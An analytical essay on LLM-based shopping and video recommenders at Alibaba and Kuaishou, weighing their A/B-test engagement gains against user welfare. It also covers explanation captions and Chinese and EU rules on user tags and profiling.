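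| | Endorsed on reflection | Not endorsed on reflection |
|---|---|---|
| **Chosen out of liking** | A tennis racket: accepted | Midnight crisps: can be accepted |
| **Bought out of need or pressure** | Nappies, an accounting textbook: rejected | A course for a career her parents chose: rejected |

The criterion gives the right answer for the tennis racket and the unwanted course. It provides no evidence either way for the crisps, because the interest would pass at about the same rate for people who regret them and people who don't.

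Shoppers could even endorse a smaller share of the interests that pass the test than of all their interests. In a hypothetical example, a model infers 100 interests, of which people would endorse 80. Of those 80, 50 come from liking and 30 from need. Of the other 20, 18 come from liking and 2 from pressure. The test accepts the 68 that come from liking, and people would endorse 50 of those, or 74%, compared with 80% of all 100. The same thing happens whenever regrets are concentrated among the things people like, which seems plausible because few people regret buying necessities such as detergent.

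The criterion can still serve its purpose, because a feed full of cleaning products would be dull and people can find detergent without a recommender. A strict grader could also reject the crisps because the definition mentions a person's values, but the shopper's record may look the same whether or not she regrets buying them.

The Alibaba team could test how well the criterion tracks reflective interests by showing a few thousand users their inferred interests and asking which they would like to keep. If users kept interests that met the criterion much more often than those that didn't, meeting it would be useful evidence that users endorse an interest.

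## What live tests have measured

Alibaba and Kuaishou have tested their reasoning recommenders on real users, and the recommenders increased engagement in every published A/B test. The published results don't include users' opinions of the recommendations.

### Six deployments

All the changes in the table are relative. For example, a 6.33% rise in the click-through rate could mean that people clicked on 5.3% of the products they saw instead of 5%.

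| System | Length and traffic | Compared with | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RecGPT, version 1 | 17 to 20 June 2025; 1% per group | Taobao's existing recommender | Click-through +6.33%, product page views +9.47%, dwell time +4.82%, additions to cart +3.91% |
| RecGPT, version 2 | Two weeks; 1% per group | Version 1 | Click-through +3.01%, product page views +3.64%, value of completed purchases +2.11% |
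| RecGPT, version 3 | Length not stated; 1% per group | Version 2 | Click-through +1.00%, transactions +1.97%, sales value +3.97%, daily users +0.56% |
| RecGPT-Mobile | One month; tens of millions of users | Not stated | Clicks +1.8%, payments +2.7%, sales value +2.5% |
| OneRec-Think | One week; 1.29% in the test group | Kuaishou's existing model | Time in app +0.159%, shares +0.758%, likes +0.019% |
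| OneReason | Ten days; 5% per group | Existing system for local-services ads | Revenue +8.234%, ads shown +10.332% |

Version 2's figures cover only the product grid, while version 3's cover the whole home-page feed, including ads and live streams. Across the whole feed, version 2 raised click-through by 1.50% and completed purchases by 0.34%, which were smaller gains than in the product grid.

*RecGPT Technical Report* describes a one-month test, but its results table covers only four days, which is too short to tell a lasting improvement from curiosity about unfamiliar products. Alibaba also drew the test users from the most active third, so the results may not hold for people who rarely open the app.

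*RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* gives the rise in click-through as 2.98% in its abstract, 3.01% in its introduction and results table, and 4.68% in its conclusion. The figures above come from the results table. All three are increases, but the differences between them are as large as some of the effects these companies care about. According to Liu and colleagues, the industry considers even a 0.1% improvement substantial. For someone who spends an hour a day on Kuaishou, OneRec-Think's gain would be about six more seconds a day. The team repeated the test several times and consistently found gains, so chance is a less likely explanation.

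Because these tests compare whole systems, they show that the new systems increased engagement, but not that reasoning about intent caused the increase. RecGPT's first version, for example, added interest profiles, a new way of finding products, and captions, any of which could have raised clicks. OneReason's deployment may not write a reasoning trace before it selects ads. The published tables also give no margins of error, so the smallest effects are hard to judge.

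### More clicks, more sales and more ads

In version 1's test, product page views rose by 9.47% but additions to the cart rose by only 3.91%, so additions per page view fell by about 5% (1.0391 / 1.0947 ≈ 0.95). Users may have enjoyed browsing more widely, or the system may have become better at attracting clicks than at finding things they wanted to buy.

RecGPT-Mobile increased payments more than clicks on all four Taobao pages where Zhang and colleagues tested it. On the payment confirmation page, for example, payments rose by 2.3% and clicks by 1.3%. The extra clicks were evidently not just idle browsing, but payments don't measure whether people were still happy with their purchases a week later.

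Version 2's test reported both completed purchases and gross merchandise value, which also includes returned or uncompleted orders. In the product grid, completed purchases rose by 2.11% and gross value by 3.39%. Assuming returned or uncompleted orders originally made up 20% of gross value, they must have grown by about 8.5% to produce that gap. Part of the gap could be chance, but version 2 may have increased unwanted orders faster than wanted ones. Alibaba could check this by publishing the return rate for each group.

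Version 3 increased sales value by about twice the percentage that it increased the number of transactions, so the average transaction grew by about 2%. *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* interprets similar figures from the product grid as evidence that recommendations better match what people intend to buy. The figures would also fit a system that recommends more expensive products to people who would have been just as happy with cheaper ones, such as a $20 bath thermometer instead of a $12 one.

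OneReason's revenue gain came partly from showing people more ads. The Kuaishou team tested the system's two parts separately as well as together:

| Use of OneReason | Ads shown | Revenue | Revenue per ad shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing ads itself | +0.940% | +4.528% | about +3.6% |
| Training the faster OneRec model | +6.831% | +4.636% | about −2.1% |
| Both | +10.332% | +8.234% | about −1.9% |

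The last column is calculated from the other two. When OneReason chose ads itself, each ad earned more, which suggests better matching. The combined system earned slightly less per ad but showed many more ads.

*OneReason Technical Report* also says that conversions rose by 12.643% and clicks by 1.709% with the combined system. It reports a slightly higher click-through rate, but with 10% more ads shown, that rate should have fallen unless the tables count different things. In the version that chose ads directly, revenue rose most among the least active users, by 13.323%, compared with 2.419% among the most active. The team attributes this to the model inferring interests from a short history. That could help new users find useful local services, but the revenue figures don't measure how many did.

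### Variety and return visits

RecGPT's first version increased the diversity of the categories people clicked on by 6.96%, but increased the diversity of the categories it showed them by only 0.11%. People may have clicked on a wider range because the system found better products within each category.

The rise in diversity could also be a side effect of people clicking more. Someone who opens 11 products has one more chance to reach a new category than someone who opens ten. *RecGPT Technical Report* doesn't give the formula for diversity, so it is unclear whether the measure corrects for this. Comparing the same number of clicks from each group would be fairer.

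Version 2 raised the share of recommended products that users had not interacted with before by 11.46% in the grid. This shows that the system explores more, which is important under the service view. The increase doesn't show whether people welcomed the new products, because a random selection from Taobao's catalog would also score very well on novelty.

In version 2's test, the share of users still active after 14 days rose by 0.04%, and the share still active after 30 days rose by 0.05%. If 80% of users normally came back after 30 days, the gain would be about four more users in every 10,000. Alibaba doesn't explain how a two-week test produced a 30-day result, but it may have kept tracking the groups after the test ended.

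Version 3's 0.56% increase in daily users is larger. Both results are evidence that the new systems don't quickly drive people away. They are weaker evidence about whether people form habits they regret, since those habits can also bring people back.

### Why dwell time is hard to interpret

Alibaba classifies dwell time, the average time people spend on recommended items, as a measure of "user experience". The abstract of *RecGPT Technical Report* cites the 4.82% increase in dwell time as evidence of greater satisfaction. Kuaishou treats a similar measure, time spent in the app, as a measure of engagement.

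Suppose the midnight shopper normally spends ten minutes on recommended products, and the new system adds 29 seconds. The extra time is a benefit if she uses it to compare two good thermometers, and a drawback if she needs it to make sense of confusing descriptions. If she spends it looking at crisps after she meant to go to bed, whether it is a benefit depends on how she feels about her snacking.

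Longer dwell time isn't clearly the right goal for shopping. If a recommender put the right thermometer at the top of a shopper's screen, she could buy it and close the app in one minute instead of ten. She would probably be delighted, even though her dwell time would fall by 90%.

Time is a more natural measure for entertainment, since people open a video app partly to spend time there. But in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, two feeds can produce identical visit lengths while one leaves the user much better off. Dwell time is more useful when combined with other evidence, such as whether a search ended in a purchase the person kept. On its own, the 4.82% increase is consistent with both the service view and the engagement view.

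### The study of repetitive pages

Alibaba looked beyond engagement in a questionnaire study of RecGPT's first version. Evaluators read the histories of 500 randomly selected active users and, on their behalf, judged pages from the old and new systems for repetition. A judgment counted only if all three evaluators agreed.

The repetition rate fell from 37.1% to 36.2%. In the first four positions, where users look most, it fell from 27.7% to 25.3%. Ads accounted for some of the remaining repetition. Without them, the overall drop was 1.57 percentage points instead of 0.88.

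If the rates refer to 500 pages per system, the overall improvement is only four or five pages, which could easily be due to chance. Even the larger change in the first four positions would be only about 12 pages. The result is consistent with the A/B test, where the variety of categories on the screen also barely changed.

*RecGPT Technical Report* calls its evaluation a user survey, but the users did not answer the questions. This matters because an evaluator may not know when repetition is useful to a user. Four similar bath thermometers might look repetitive to an evaluator but help a shopper compare prices. The same four would annoy her the day after she bought one. An evaluator can see the purchase in her history but has to guess whether she is still comparing.

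### Asking people about their feeds

Research on social media shows that asking users can lead to quite different results. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) examined Twitter's ranking algorithm in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter had chosen for them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed.

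The participants then saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it and answered questions about its politics and how it made them feel.

People rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. The algorithm's choices also made readers angrier and worsened their opinion of their political opponents.

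Twitter's own A/B tests had found that the algorithm increased time on the platform, which on its own would have looked like a clear success. The survey found a very small benefit overall and a loss on political content. Similarly, if a Taobao recommender improved the selection of household goods but made late-night snacks harder to resist, the average might look good even though snack recommendations had become worse for some people.

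Milli and colleagues also built an alternative feed from the tweets people said they wanted. It contained less anger and hostility, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. So what people say they want can include biases they might not endorse after more thought. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and a larger selection might have produced a less one-sided feed.

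A later study suggests that the kind of engagement matters. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the values 715 American X users said they held with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from accounts the users followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.302, but the posts the algorithm promoted from those accounts tended not to, with a correlation of −0.150.

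People's likes and reposts matched their stated values much better than their replies did, perhaps because people often reply to argue. X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like, so its algorithm may learn from arguments people would rather not have. Epstein and colleagues didn't test this explanation experimentally, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people. The possibility is still a reason to report different kinds of engagement separately. For instance, OneRec-Think increased shares more than likes, which would be more encouraging if Kuaishou knew people were sharing videos they valued.

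### Live experiments that include surveys

According to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026), Facebook asks randomly selected viewers to rate, on a five-point scale, how well a video matches their interests. Facebook trains a model to predict these ratings and uses the predictions to help rank short videos. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that this increased engagement, retention and satisfaction.

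This is encouraging for the service view because it suggests that a platform can act on people's survey answers without losing engagement. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where experts from seven platforms agreed that surveys about individual posts can improve retention. But a video can match someone's interests and still keep them up too late. A platform might also choose survey questions because the answers predict return visits, which would make the survey partly another measure of engagement.

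Other experiments have found that behavior and reported experience don't necessarily change together. During the 2024 US election, researchers spent six months testing five alternative ranking algorithms on 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit and X, through a browser extension. Active time fell slightly on Facebook and Reddit and rose slightly on X. The team's summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, reports a 0.03 standard deviation reduction in political polarization, but no detectable effect on answers to the surveys shown in people's feeds.

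Economists can also estimate welfare from purchases. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment that measured consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to a buyer and what they pay. Personalized rankings produced substantial gains in surplus over a list of bestsellers, though some people gained much more than others. Consumer surplus is better evidence of welfare than sales alone because it accounts for price. But estimates of it usually infer a product's worth from people's choices, so an impulse purchase could count as a benefit even if the buyer later regretted it.

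### A test that could separate the views

An A/B test would need to measure what people think of the results after the moment has passed. Suppose Taobao asked shoppers a week later whether they were glad to have made each purchase. The following invented results show why the answers would matter:

| Per 1,000 visits | Purchases | Glad | Regretful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing recommender | 100 | 80 | 20 |
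| New recommender, as the service view predicts | 110 | 95 | 15 |
| New recommender, as the engagement view fears | 110 | 80 | 30 |

An ordinary test would measure a 10% increase in purchases in both cases. Only the later answers show that people gained in the first case and regretted all the additional purchases in the second.

The survey should cover a random sample of everyone in each group, including people who bought nothing or stopped using the app. Asking only buyers would miss people who benefited by buying nothing, such as the midnight shopper if she went to bed content after the recommender stopped showing her crisps. The survey should ask whether people found what they came for and were satisfied with the time and money they spent.

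*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* defines regret in terms of what a user lost by following a recommendation. Written as a formula, this is

regret = value of what the person would otherwise have done − value of what they did

Nobody can observe what the same person would do on the same night with both the old recommender and the new one. Randomly assigning people to one or the other makes it possible to compare the group averages, because the people using the old recommender show roughly what the others would have done without the new one.

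The test would also need more than two groups to find out whether inferring intent was responsible:

1. The existing recommender.
2. The reasoning recommender, trained on clicks and purchases as it is now.
3. The same recommender trained without stated intents, with the same data and computing power.
4. The reasoning recommender trained to predict people's later satisfaction.

The service view predicts that group 2 will be better off than groups 1 and 3. The deflationary view predicts little difference between groups 2 and 3. The engagement view predicts that group 2 will click and buy more without being better off, and that group 4 will do better because the same ability to infer intent is used for a different goal.

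Such a test is feasible for a company of Alibaba's size. It would need about 6,000 independent answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of regretted purchases from 20% to 18%. If only 1.2% of people replied, as with the film prompts that Chen and colleagues studied, that would take about 500,000 requests per group. A group with 1% of Taobao's traffic contains more people than that. The bigger problem would be bias from the low response rate, since people who regret a purchase may be more or less willing to answer than others. Alibaba could check for this by paying a smaller random sample to reply and comparing their answers with the rest.

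The test should run for months, with each group's recommender trained only on that group's behavior. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* found that a temporary campaign kept affecting engagement after it ended because the recommender had learned from people's response to it. A survey could have a similar effect if questions about regret made people shop more carefully. Asking the same questions in every group would keep the comparison fair.

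An average can hide serious harm to a few people. If 2% of shoppers went from regretting 20% of their purchases to regretting 40%, and everyone bought about the same amount, the overall share of regretted purchases would rise only from 20% to 20.4%. Before the test, researchers could ask a sample of people which habits they wanted to change, then check whether the new recommender made those habits easier or harder for them to change.

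## What users can see, correct and state

Suppose the midnight shopper is buying the bath thermometer for a colleague, but Taobao's system has inferred that she has a new baby. If the app showed her that inference, she could correct it in a few seconds. An ordinary click predictor doesn't produce a written inference that she could check, so putting intent into words could help users even if it did little for accuracy. RecGPT's published design makes little use of this advantage. The only RecGPT text that the reports describe showing to shoppers is a short caption attached to a product.

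### A reason in ten characters

*RecGPT Technical Report* presents the captions as answers to "why is this product recommended to me". A language model receives a user interest, product details and the date, and writes a caption of 6 to 10 Chinese characters. The caption should express the connection between the interest and the product in a conversational tone if they are plausibly related, and otherwise describe the product's qualities. The instructions allow jokes, metaphors and puns, but not invented features, exaggerated claims, stock slogans or near copies of the product's title.

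The team's examples pair a backpack with an interest in outdoor travel. A good caption describes the bag as a companion for journeys through mountains and rivers. The team would reject a caption about carrying office documents, because it ignores the interest, and one promising that the bag is fireproof and lasts forever. It would also reject a caption that addresses "MsZhang" by name and urges her to buy quickly. Human evaluators passed 95.8% of the tuned model's captions, up from 30.0% before tuning.

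Writing a new caption for every user and product would take too long, so Alibaba prepares captions in advance. Software assigns each item tag to a product category, then pairs the interest behind the tag with the products in that category. The model writes captions for these pairs, and the system stores the captions in a table. Before showing someone a product, the system looks for an entry that matches both the product and one of the person's interests.

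The caption therefore doesn't show why the system showed that person the product. Suppose a thermometer makes the short list because people with similar clicks often buy one, and the shopper's profile also includes parenting. The table could supply "Temperature control for mom's peace of mind" whether or not the parenting interest led to the thermometer. The quality checks cover relevance, factual accuracy, clarity and safety, but they wouldn't catch the difference, because the accuracy check concerns the product's features, not the reason for showing it.

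The length limit isn't the obstacle. 因你搜过水温计, which means "because you searched for a water thermometer", has only seven characters.

### Captions that have to be attractive

After running the captions, the Alibaba team found them generic, repetitive and slow to reflect seasons and events. *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* describes a new method in which the model writes a style guide before it writes the caption. For a children's toy in the holiday season, the guide might specify a playful, gentle tone that creates an emotional connection with parents. The resulting caption is "Spins like a blue butterfly in the air."

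The team also added timeliness, informativeness and attractiveness as criteria. Attractiveness covers emotional appeal and persuasive power, and elsewhere the report defines it as the ability to arouse curiosity and engagement.

A separate diversity score favors unusual words. The system keeps the 160 most recent captions and gives each word in a new one the score

word score = log(160 / (n + 1))

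where n is the number of stored captions that contain the word. The caption's diversity score is the average over its words, and the caption earns no reward if that average is below a threshold. A word that appears in none of the stored captions scores log 160, or about 5.1. One that appears in 79 of them scores log 2, or about 0.7. If every caption began with "because you searched for", those words would score close to zero. Standard wording makes explanations easy to understand and compare, but this score counts against it.

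Under the expanded criteria, human evaluators gave the top rating to 40.73% of version 2's captions and 36.03% of version 1's. Both are far below the earlier 95.8%, probably because the criteria are stricter.

Some of the new captions are informative. "Quench Your Little One's Skin" at least indicates that a lotion is moisturizing and meant for children, but "Wrapped in Autumn Sunshine", for a wool-blend cardigan, only adds a mood. Both are more like advertising copy than explanations, though the accuracy rules make them better than much of it.

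### What a correction would have to change

It is unclear whether Taobao lets shoppers view or edit the interests that RecGPT infers. *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* describes models and human annotators reading the memory, but does not describe shoppers doing so. Taobao may have a settings page for this that the report had no reason to mention.

The memory already contains most of what such a page would need, including pointers to the behavior behind each unit. The page could show the shopper "Infant care" next to her thermometer search and let her delete or rewrite the entry. She might well find an error, since about one in six labels was wrong in Alibaba's own check.

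However, a deleted unit might come back. If the shopper deleted "Infant care" and then bought her colleague a baby towel and some bibs, those purchases would no longer match any unit, so the next two-monthly update could create "Infant care" again.

Rewriting the entry would work better. If it read "buys presents for a colleague's baby, has no children", the planner could suggest gift wrap instead of nappies. Storing profiles as free text makes this correction possible, which is an advantage over fixed tags such as "parent". But the system also rewrites entries when new evidence arrives, so it would have to avoid replacing the shopper's own words with another guess.

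Even a lasting correction would affect only part of the recommender, because retrieval and ranking also depend on her past behavior. If she had spent an evening looking at baby clothes for her colleague, she might keep seeing them even if her profile were accurate.

The latent tokens are hard to correct directly, because the shopper can't read them and the text decoded from them may not represent them faithfully. She would have to correct the memory or exclude some of her recent behavior, and the model would then compute new tokens from the changed input.

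### China's right to delete tags

Chinese law has required some of these controls since March 2022. The *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022, translated by DigiChina) apply to services in mainland China that use algorithms to recommend, rank, filter or generate information, so they cover both Taobao and Kuaishou.

Article 17 contains the main rights. A platform must offer users either an option that doesn't target their individual characteristics or a convenient way to switch algorithmic recommendation off. It must also let them choose or delete the "user tags" it uses to target them. If an algorithm has a major influence on users' rights and interests, the platform must give an explanation. Article 16 requires the platform to publish the basic principles, purposes and main workings of the recommender.

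The rules don't define a user tag. An entry such as "Parenting and baby care" in RecGPT's first version would count on any ordinary reading, and so would the label of a memory unit in the third. It is less clear whether the written summary counts. Article 10 regulates both "user models" and user tags, while the right of deletion in Article 17 mentions only tags. A platform could therefore argue that a paragraph about a user is part of the user model, so the user has no right to delete it. That reading would defeat the purpose of the right, because the planner would still use the summary after the user deleted the label. Article 17 also doesn't give users a right to rewrite a tag or see the evidence for it.

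Latent tokens are even less like tags, since a single token may not correspond to an interest that a user could choose or delete. The option to turn off targeting based on personal characteristics is more useful here because it applies whenever the platform uses those characteristics, whether it stores them as labels, paragraphs or numbers.

Other articles affect what a system may infer and why. Article 8 prohibits models that lead users to addiction or excessive consumption. This might apply to the midnight snacks, but the article sets no threshold. A draft of Article 10 also prohibited "discriminatory or biased user tags", but the final version dropped those words. They could have affected RecGPT, which compares purchases with a user's age and gender to decide which were presents.

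The penalties are small for companies of this size. Regulators first respond to a breach of Article 17 with a warning or public criticism and set a deadline for fixing the problem. If the platform refuses or the case is serious, they suspend updates to the service and impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000), unless another law sets a different penalty.

*Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, a 2022 Chinese article translated by the US think tank CSIS, describes trying Taobao's option to turn off personalization. Its writer, an IT professional who was deliberately looking for such options, still needed some time to find them in several major apps. The article argues that companies have an incentive to hide the option and suggests requiring them to get users' permission before personalizing anything.

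A switch also removes more than the one mistake the shopper wants to fix. The shopper would lose the useful suggestions for running gear along with the ones for nappies.

### What Europe requires platforms to disclose

The EU's Digital Services Act focuses more on describing the system than on letting users correct their profiles. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain their recommenders in their terms and conditions. According to *Recommender Systems*, an unofficial guide to the Act, the explanation includes the most important criteria, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options users have to change or influence the results.

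A platform with a system like RecGPT could comply by stating that it infers interests from purchases and searches, without telling a shopper it has inferred that she has a baby. Latent tokens make even the general description harder to write, because the platform's engineers may not know which parts of a user's history influenced the tokens most.

Article 38 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. The Act uses the definition of profiling in the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which is broader than the guide's description of profiling as tracking people across services. The GDPR definition includes using someone's data from a single service to evaluate their interests. A feed without profiling could therefore use neither the written memory nor any latent tokens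 computed from it.

Neither article lets users edit an individual inference. The GDPR separately gives people the right to see their personal data and have errors corrected, but a description such as "devoted fan" is harder to prove wrong than an address. China's right to delete tags is more direct, though it may not cover the free text.

### Steering a feed by refusing

Without such controls, people can still try to steer a recommender by ignoring what they don't want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* uses game theory to work out when this succeeds. As in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, each user has a reflective system 2 and an impulsive system 1. Here, system 2 decides whether to open an item, and system 1 determines how long the user stays. The platform's goal is to keep users as long as possible. It knows how different kinds of users behave,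 and it updates its guess about which kind a user is each time that user opens or refuses an item.

Suppose a feed contains snack videos and running videos. Everyone watches a snack video for ten minutes on average and a running video for four. The shopper gets a value of 6 from each snack video she opens and 10 from each running video, but many other users prefer the snack videos.

If she opens every snack video, the platform has no reason to show her anything else, even if it knows exactly what she prefers. Running videos become the better choice for the platform only if she opens fewer than 40% of the snack videos, because at 40% each snack video shown brings an average of 0.4 × 10 = 4 minutes, the same as a running video.

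The first video she sees depends on how other users behave. Suppose a share p of users refuse all snack videos, the rest open everything, and the platform plans only one video ahead. A snack video yields an average of 10(1 − p) minutes and a running video yields 4, so the platform will show her a snack video first unless more than 60% of users refuse them.

If the feed does start with a snack video, the shopper can refuse it, which shows that she isn't one of the snack lovers. She gets nothing from that video but sees running videos from then on. Over N videos, refusing is worth 10(N − 1) to her and going along is worth 6N. Refusing is therefore better only if

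10(N − 1) > 6N, which means N > 2.5

The paper's general condition for such cases gives the same number:

horizon > r_b / (r_b − r_a)

Here r_b is the value of the content she prefers, r_a is the value of the tempting content, and the horizon is roughly how many items ahead she takes into account. If snack videos were worth 9 to her instead of 6, the required horizon would be 10 videos. She therefore has to look furthest ahead when the two kinds of content are close in value, which is also when she gains least from each improved recommendation.

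A user who doesn't look far enough ahead opens everything, and the platform keeps showing her snack videos. In the first example, she loses 4 per video for as long as she uses the feed. The more patient user takes a fixed loss at the start.

The paper then adds a cheap signal, such as a small button for showing disinterest. Suppose pressing it costs the shopper 0.5 in effort. The button now identifies her preferences, so she no longer has to refuse the first snack video outright. She can open it with a probability just under 40%, which is worth about 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 on average. The condition becomes

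2.4 − 0.5 + 10(N − 1) > 6N, which means N > 2.025

The required horizon falls by 19%. If snack videos are worth 9, it falls by 31%, from 10 videos to 6.9.

The button works because it identifies her as someone who will open few snack videos, which makes running videos more profitable to show her. The platform is free to ignore the button, and an engagement-maximizing platform would do best to ignore it if she pressed it and then opened every snack video anyway. The button is therefore less useful to the midnight shopper if she can't stop herself from opening the snack offers. The model assumes that system 2 always controls the decision to open a video or offer. It also assumes that users know what each kind of content is worth to them, and the paper doesn't test its predictions on real people.

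### Feeds that take requests

A typed request can do more than a button if the platform commits to following it even when the user's clicks suggest something else. Instagram now offers this kind of control on a large scale. *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (December 2025) announced "Your Algorithm" for Reels, Instagram's short videos. The company extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and to the main feed that June, for people who use the app in English.

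The feature opens with an AI-generated summary of the topics that influence a user's recommendations. Users can type topics they want to see more or less of, and their choices apply across the app. When Instagram recommends a post because of one of these topics, it adds a label such as "From Running". Tapping the label shows related posts and lets users change their preferences.

If the labels are accurate, then unlike Taobao's captions, they identify the interest behind a recommendation in plain words and let the user change it on the spot. However, Instagram's announcement offers no way to check the labels, and an interest may be only one of several reasons a post ranked highly.

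Instagram's controls seemed to have some effect in one reporter's trial, described in Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*. The reporter added snowboarding and was surprised by how quickly the feed seemed to adjust, although Instagram labeled a skiing clip as snowboarding. Users can't ask for fewer ads.

Other apps have similar tools. Search Engine Land compares the feature to TikTok's earlier Manage Topics. Threads, Meta's text-based network, has "Dear Algo", which Meta's *User Control* lists as another way to enter topics directly. Threads users can also build separate feeds around chosen topics or people.

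Topics can't express everything people might want. The shopper may be happy to see crisps when she plans her groceries but not after ten at night. "Less about snacks" would remove them at both times. A language model could in principle follow the full request, much as OneRec-Think did in the demonstration with relaxing videos. Instagram's announcement includes no figures on whether people are happier with their feeds after changing them.

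### When people don't ask, or ask for the wrong thing

A writer at Social Media Today expects few people to use Instagram's controls, because most just want to open the app and scroll. This is an opinion, but it fits the MovieLens study, in which members ignored nearly all requests to predict their own ratings. Answering takes effort right away, while the benefit comes later and may be hard to notice.

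Low use may also reflect poor design that makes controls hard to find, as the Chinese writer's search through app settings showed. A label on the post itself, like Instagram's, should get more use than a page several menus deep because it appears where users notice the mistake.

Controls can also be valuable when few people use them. Taobao's home-page feed serves hundreds of millions of people a day. If 1% of 100 million users corrected one inferred interest each, the platform would have a million examples of its model's mistakes. It could use these corrections to learn, for instance, how often a bath thermometer is bought as a present, and to make better guesses about people who never open the settings. People who correct their profiles may differ from those who don't, so the platform would need to account for that.

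Stated wishes can also mislead. The news readers whose stated interests overlapped little with their clicks may have forgotten to list topics they value, and a feed based only on their lists would leave those topics out. The feed that Milli and colleagues built from stated wishes was one-sided, and people might not endorse it if they saw what it omitted.

Users' answers can also depend on where and when they are asked. Instagram lets people share their list of interests with friends, which could encourage them to choose topics that look good. The shopper might request fewer snack offers if asked at lunch, but type "crisps" if asked at 11:40 p.m.

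Her lunchtime request is probably closer to what she wants on reflection, but she may still click on the few snack offers that remain after she makes it. A recommender that treats the request as one more signal for predicting clicks will then gradually bring the snacks back, while one that follows it forever could keep hiding them long after she has changed her mind. It would be better to follow the request for a few weeks and then ask her again, preferably during the day.
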